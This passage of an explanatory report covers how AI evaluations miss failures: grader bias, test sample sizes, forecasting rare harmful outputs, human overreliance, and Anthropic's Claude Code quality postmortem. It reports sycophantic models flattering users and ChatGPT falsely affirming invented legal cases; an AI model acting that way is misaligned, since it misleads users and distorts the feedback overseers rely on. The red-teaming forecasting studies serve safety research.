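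Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that uncertainty on hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. Half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and on the general requests it was larger in the bigger Qwen2.5 models, at 4.9 points with 7 billion weights and 11.9 points with 32 billion. Its size in the newest graders is uncertain, because most of the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and Lukassen and colleagues did not test for this bias.

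Models also differ in how strongly they favour their own answers when grading. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a relatively strong preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a weak one in GPT-4o when they graded answers about images. Most of the Qwen models it tested also favoured answers from other Qwen models, so a company that avoids self-grading by using another model from the same family may keep part of the bias.

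### Agreement with people

A grader free of these biases could still disagree with the people whose judgement it replaces. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave graders 5,003 judgements to make, each about one quality of one text, and compared the results with human ratings. They used three inexpensive language models from 2026 and Jev, a typed decision model. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. Four of the seven sets with graded levels show the pattern:

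| Texts rated | Graders with one another | Graders with people | Each person with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Replies by AI assistants | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Answers to everyday questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

In all seven sets, the automatic graders agreed more with one another than with people. This doesn't always mean they were worse than a human rater. For the dialogues and everyday questions, the graders matched the human ratings better than individual people matched one another, so the human ratings are an uncertain standard.

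The three language models failed more clearly at grading essays. They gave the exact human rating 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for a human rater. Their marks were lower than people's, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the instructions did not state. For the assistants' replies, a program that always gave the same rating would have given the exact human rating 60% of the time, more often than any of the three models did.

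The graders also made the same mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies made those errors too. A second grader's approval therefore adds little evidence, and people have to check a sample of the verdicts to find errors that all the graders share.

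### How many questions are enough?

With perfect questions and perfect marking, a small test can still miss a real decline. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 79%. A team tests the old and new versions on separate sets of n questions each. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard error of

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / n)

With 1,000 questions per version, this is about 1.8 percentage points, so the real decline of 1 point is lost in the noise. The team wants to limit false alarms to 5% and to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula then adds two constants, 1.96 for the false alarms and 0.84 for the power:

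n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600

The team would need about 25,600 questions for each version, many more than most benchmarks contain. SWE-bench Verified has 500.

Using the same questions for both versions reduces this number, because a hard question is hard for both and no longer adds noise to the comparison. Only the questions whose results differ matter. Suppose 5.5% of answers change from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right. The decline is still 1 point, but the variance per question is now about 0.055 + 0.045 = 0.10, compared with 0.33 before. The team needs

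n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,850

questions, which it can use for both versions. If only 2% of answers change, about 1,570 questions are enough. A team that cares only about declines can also use a one-sided test, which needs roughly a fifth fewer.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon turned this idea into a test for compressed models and changes to serving software, based on statistician Quinn McNemar's 1947 method. If a change does no harm, an answer that flips is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers flip, 550 for the worse and 450 for the better. A harmless change would produce 550 or more flips for the worse out of 1,000 less than once in a thousand tests, so the decline is almost certainly real.

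The researchers first checked that the test did not raise false alarms. They reran Llama 3.1 8B with different hardware and software, which changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the results through harmless rounding. The test flagged none of these versions. It did flag a version that used 8-bit numbers for part of the calculation and had lost 0.79 points of accuracy. A harmless change would produce such a lopsided result about once in 60,000 times.

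The paper emphasises a decline of 0.29 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B tested on 20,282 questions. It combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a decline as significant if any of the three gave a p-value below 5%. For this model, the p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Using three tests raises the chance of a false alarm, and a strict correction would multiply the smallest p-value by three, giving 7.5%. The method can detect declines of this size, but this example is borderline. The same rule also flagged a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost only 0.11 points. Pooling all the questions gave a p-value of 21%, but the other two ways of combining the benchmarks gave about 1.4% and 1.3%, so the decline was probably concentrated in one or a few benchmarks.

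Developers can also shorten testing by dropping questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 of these. Without them, the test took about half as long and still caught 86% of the cases where 4-bit compression changed an answer from right to wrong or wrong to right.

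Running a paired test through the live routing system might have helped Anthropic notice its misrouted requests in August 2025. If 2% of answers had flipped between right and wrong, a one-sided version would have needed about 9,500 questions to detect the 0.36-point drop in the earlier example.

### What ten thousand clean tests allow

Some failures matter even if they are far too rare to change an average, such as instructions for making a poison. A team may test for one of these 10,000 times and never see it. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tests is

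(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%. For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests could still produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be much lower or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need about three million clean tests.

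The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Rerunning the same tests on an unchanged model would do little to reveal a failure that depends on an unusual request that the tests don't include.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

Even when a model passes every query in a test, the results can provide more information than the passes alone, because some queries come closer to causing a failure than others. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by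 using the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a particular harmful answer.

Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few highest. The method sorts the queries and looks at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. In many of the researchers' experiments, the growth followed a regular pattern, in which each tenfold increase in the number of queries divided −ln p for the worst query by about the same factor. An example with invented numbers and a factor of 1.5 shows the calculation:

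| Worst query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A team that tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast is that 100,000 queries would probably include one that fails about once in every 60 attempts. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest values, fit a straight line through them and extend it. Extreme value theory explains why the highest values often follow such a line. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

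The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were far off. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

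They also calculated the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if the probability for each query is low, as with repeated prompt injection attempts. A developer who fixes only the queries most likely to fail may therefore leave most of the risk.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still help distinguish a failure likely to occur once a year from one likely to occur a thousand times a day. But the ten highest values determine the whole forecast, so a slightly different test set can change it. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the measured range. The researchers could check this only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, because they could not run billions of queries. Most of their experiments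 measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words.

The strongest assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Attackers change their requests when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probabilities more efficiently and reports reliable forecasts, but it randomly split one collection of paraphrased requests, using 30% for testing and 70% for the simulated deployment. Both groups came from the same 309 original requests, and the deployment group was little more than twice as large as the test group, which makes the task much easier than forecasting real use.

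*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes a random sample of real conversations and has the new model write the next reply. For six of nine kinds of forbidden content, this predicted the rate after release better than deliberately difficult prompts did. The method addresses the mismatch between test and use, but the rule of three still applies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such a simulation loses precision as the behaviour becomes very rare.

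Researchers have also tried training models to make their failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that its results on a small set of tasks better predict its worst result on a large set. Like the other methods, this one needs a score for how close the model came to failure, so it can't forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure.

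## Why do experienced developers and users overlook errors?

People who read a model's output can notice failures that no test measures, but how closely they read depends on what they expect to find. They tend to form those expectations as they would about another person. A colleague who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add, so nobody checks the colleague's sums, but a language model may do a hard task and fail an easier one.

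### From one good answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies the "human generalization function", the rule by which someone who has seen a model answer one question predicts whether it will get another one right.

In one example, the better model gives more wrong answers. The first model can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. If the second model's user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but its user gives it questions it can't answer.

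To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The revisions they did make followed a pattern, and BERT, a small language model, could predict from the text of the two questions whether people would revise their estimates, with an AUC of 0.81.

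Vafa and colleagues then gave benchmark questions to eight models and compared the results with the expectations that BERT predicted. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the chance of success that people expect. The score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The number α sets how heavily a mistake counts. A user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not has an α of 1, and one who demands 99% confidence has an α of 99. The researchers divided each model's total by its highest possible total. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. With α at 99, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392.

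That reversal is small. It arises because GPT-4's mistakes were a bit harder to foresee, and it doesn't mean that GPT-4 made more of them. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the division removes the credit for getting fewer wrong. On the questions each model got wrong, people would have given it a little over a 60% chance of being right, slightly more for GPT-4. These expectations also came from seeing a single answer, and someone who has used a model for months has seen far more.

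### Explaining a rule without being able to use it

A natural way to check whether a model understands a task is to ask it to explain the idea behind it. This works fairly well with people because their misunderstandings are consistent. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant text x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of examples for which any person who agrees with f* on all of S also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has Potemkin understanding if

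f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A model can pass a test that would prove a person understands a concept, and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that the words didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The reported failure rate for these questions is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means guessing.

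Critics can object that defining a concept is too easy a test, since students also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required some correct yes-or-no answers, and found that later performance was only modestly better under this stricter test. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would get all ten right in only about 35% of attempts, if its errors are independent.

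The tasks might also be hard for people. The paper gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these are weaker evidence than scores from a human comparison group. The models tested are also old by now. In a separate test of whether models agreed with their own examples, inconsistency was 0.64 for GPT-4o and only 0.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini, where 1 is again the level expected from guessing. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, applied the concepts no more reliably than most of the other models. Despite these limitations, a model's correct explanation of a rule is weak evidence that it has followed the rule in its work.

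### People who think they did better than they did

Users can misjudge their own performance as well as the model's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with access to ChatGPT. They first reported the study in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* and later published it as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

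The participants got 12.98 problems right on average, compared with 9.45 for people who took the same test without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.50 right on average, and nobody scored above 16. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants did with its help, although 55% of them beat that figure.

Participants also rated their confidence after each problem, from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 82.5 for correct answers and 77.0 for wrong ones, so confidence was only a weak guide to which answers to recheck. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and often just copied in the question and accepted the result. A second experiment with 452 people, who could earn money by judging their scores accurately, produced the same pattern.

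The finding about AI literacy received the most attention. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Self-rated skill at using AI and at judging it critically had no significant link with overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in the university's statement that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence, which is a broader claim than these results support. Since participants rated their own literacy, some of them may rate themselves highly on everything. The experiment doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it also gives no sign that knowledge protected them from overconfidence.

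Overestimation also depends on what people are asked. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. On average, all five groups, including those who had worked with AI, slightly underestimated their scores, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Psychologists first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

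| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictitious and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures don't predict how often a real system would mislead hospital staff.

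Training in the use of AI might help doctors resist bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested this with doctors who could choose whether to consult a language model. Some received advice with errors, and the rest received advice without them. The newsletter AI-Rx reports results that appear to come from this trial, in which the group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but if this is the same trial, both groups had access to AI. The difference would then reflect the harm done by the errors, and wouldn't tell us whether doctors would do better without AI.

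*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without help. It also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, so users may check least carefully when they most need to.

### Programmers who felt faster

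The best-known measurement of experts' misjudgement concerns speed, not correctness. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The programmers recorded their working time, and the researchers compared the times for tasks where AI was allowed with those where it was not, adjusting for difficulty.

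| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, according to the programmers' own time records, but they believed afterwards that it had taken about 80.

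The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't generally bad at judging time. But a programmer does each task only once, and so can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. Screen recordings suggest how the impression that AI saved time could arise. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Some found that the work took less effort with AI, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

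The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part. A participant in the first trial reported the same behaviour in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* and warned that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

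Developers may still overestimate how much AI helps them, even if it no longer slows them down. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

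AI may still save developers a lot of time. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. Nobody did the same work by hand to check these estimates, so the 2025 trial remains the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured gains in the same people.

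Faster coding can also shift work to reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The data can't show that AI caused these increases, but a developer who counts only the time spent writing code would miss them.

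### Why fluent errors survive review

Clumsy writing, an obvious gap or a strange format often makes a reader look more closely. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent AI answers remove these signs of difficulty, so people are more likely to accept an answer than verify it.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a 301-person experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards an AI system's expressed confidence, and the effect lasted after the system was removed.

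Checking also becomes less rewarding as models improve. Suppose it takes five minutes to check an answer properly. A reviewer finds an error every 25 minutes on average if one answer in five is wrong, but only every 250 minutes if one in 50 is wrong, with nearly all of that time spent on correct answers. On most days it is then sensible to save time by reading more quickly, but the remaining errors may be the ones that look most plausible.

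The most public examples come from lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had practised for about 30 years. When he couldn't find one of the cases elsewhere, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases either and told the court. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

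An invented legal citation has the right format, with plausible parties, a court, a volume and a page number. In a human colleague's work, that much detail would be good evidence that someone had looked the case up. Anyone with a legal database can check whether the case exists, yet the errors have continued. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, listed more than 500 cases worldwide by November 2025. Many of them involve people who represented themselves, not lawyers, and the database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court dealt with.

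Users may have less reason to check an answer they like. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering replies made participants surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. Flattery can therefore raise the thumbs-up counts and satisfaction scores that developers hope will help them detect it.

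Errors are also harder to catch when agents report on their own work. A manager who assigns an open research question usually has no known answer to compare the report with, so they have to rerun the experiments or inspect the data to see whether it is accurate.

### When people do catch errors

Expertise helps most when it gives someone an independent view of the answer. The very experienced radiologists had one, which probably explains why they resisted wrong suggestions more often. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. However, the survey relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking. Self-confidence can also be a disadvantage. In another study that Koch reviews, people who overestimated themselves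 rejected good advice.

Doctors can also underuse a good model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. It also cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they are trained in AI.

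The evidence on training is mixed for students too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites an earlier study in which a short lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Training may need to change what people do with each answer, because they can't tell from a general warning which answer is wrong.

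Interface design can supply some of that information. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which people judged their own ability better, and made better decisions about what to delegate, when explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from theirs. An explanation that only justifies the model's answer gives the user nothing to compare it with. Koch therefore suggests asking users for their own prediction before they see the model's reasoning. The feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling* reduced how much people delegated to AI but didn't make their self-assessments significantly more accurate.

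People have sometimes noticed problems that the measurements did not show. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off even though its scores looked good, and a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs a model had missed were in patients without a chest drain. They were looking at actual outputs and did not need to know in advance what to measure. A team could find out how often these concerns are false alarms by having testers write them down before each release and comparing them with the faults users later report.

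## How do hidden failures come to light after release?

After release, users read most of a model's output, so their complaints are often the first sign of a failure that the developer's tests missed. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

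### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and settings. All three changes were to the harness, so developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) did not have these problems.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. This setting affects how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the new default, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change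 on 7 April.

Anthropic had measured this loss but misjudged how much users would mind it. The loss was hidden only from users who had missed the message. One of these users wrote on the forum Hacker News that they learned of the new default after the quality of the output collapsed, and that they lost about a day of work as a result.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the context shows why the model made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recent conversations, which makes the next message cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache expires and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to reduce that work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back.

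Suppose a programmer sends 20 messages, goes to lunch and then sends ten more, and the model writes one block of reasoning for each. As designed, the program would delete blocks 1 to 19 at the first message after lunch and keep everything from then on, so at the 30th message the model would have blocks 20 to 29. Because of the bug, the program would delete all but the latest block at every message after lunch, leaving the model with only block 29. In practice, the model kept working, but it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool because its context no longer included the reasons for its earlier steps. The shortened text also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

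The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual functions, tests of the whole program, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a state that short automated tests never reach unless someone designs them to. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. One involved message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

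Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automatic code reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the related code, but missed it when using Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was faulty and does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on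 20 April.

The postmortem doesn't give the number of questions in that evaluation or the number of evaluations that showed no drop. A single 3% drop among many results could be due to chance, but that is less likely because two models showed the same drop.

### How Anthropic first answered the complaints

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. In early April, a user named Stella Laurenzo drew a detailed public reply with an analysis of her own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes her analysis, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing immediately, and that it reasoned less.

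Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team thanked Laurenzo and offered two main explanations. Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning and no longer saved it in local transcripts, so an analysis of those transcripts could wrongly suggest that the model was reasoning less. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort, but it had announced the change and users could reverse it. These explanations were reasonable, and Laurenzo had dated a large drop in reasoning to late February, before any of the three changes. But the caching bug was active when Cherny replied, and Anthropic had not yet found it.

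A few hours later, Cherny had read five transcripts from a user. The default effort could not explain the failures in them, because every request had used high effort. The model had written no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. Cherny suspected a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and suggested turning it off. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so these failures may have had a further cause.

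Meanwhile, Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's report on the code-hosting site GitHub, and some users concluded that the company was denying the problem in public while investigating it elsewhere. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" and that some cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made the product worse to save it. Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models, but also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. In its postmortem, Anthropic gave speed as the main reason for the lower effort and the deleted reasoning. Both changes would also have reduced the computing needed if they had worked as planned, so the public evidence can't settle how much saving computing power influenced them.

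Outside estimates of the damage varied widely. The head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure reflects defects, security problems and completed tasks, whereas Anthropic's 3% is only the effect of the brevity instruction on one evaluation. Nolan also cites a test in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of programming tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. The test compares two models, not Claude Code before and after the changes, so it is poor evidence of a decline in March.

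### Who notices, and how late

In the personal assistant that Wu documented, a person reading the output found roughly 70% of the silent failures. They noticed ordinary things, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in the shortest case the assistant was sending empty replies. Wu estimates that detecting such failures took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them.

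The failure that went unnoticed longest affected backups to an external disk. macOS was blocking scheduled jobs from using the disk, and Wu tested and rejected six other explanations over several weeks. The same restriction blocked some of the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results. These were taken as normal because an empty result could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the tool didn't have permission to look. The cause was finally found in the operating system's log.

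Wu found that the time a failure went unnoticed depended more on how far the fault was from any existing check than on how complex the code was. A bug inside a function usually showed up in a test or on the next run, but a job missing from the schedule produced no error because it never ran.

The 70% figure has a built-in bias. The collection excludes faults that tests caught before they reached the live system, so tests could hardly have found many of the failures in it. It also excludes failures that are still hidden, some of which may already have lasted longer than 60 days. Wu also spent half an hour each week reading the output as a user would, which is more attention than many products get. When Wu had a language model review the previous day's output, it found real faults, including an invented claim, but wrongly reported that a text had been cut off.

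A much larger study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also found that people play a bigger part in detecting failures of AI services than of other software. It compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in the company's other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
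|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in an undisclosed unit | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI therefore missed more incidents and raised more false alarms. Making them more sensitive would probably reduce missed incidents but increase false alarms.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Wu's, because most of Microsoft's incidents were not silent. Of the severe incidents Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. The rest were failed deployments and slow or failing services. Engineers as well as customers reported incidents. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the difference may have come from immature monitoring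 and may have shrunk since 2024.

Bajaj counted public incidents instead. She labelled 19 of 36, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The share varied greatly by type:

| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
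| Connections between model and application | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Evaluation | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |

Bajaj counts a failure as an evaluation failure only if the measurements themselves were at fault, so the 100% for that group follows from her definition. Without its five incidents, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 16 percentage points either way. It is not random, because she drew it from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and press reports, where serious harm is overrepresented.

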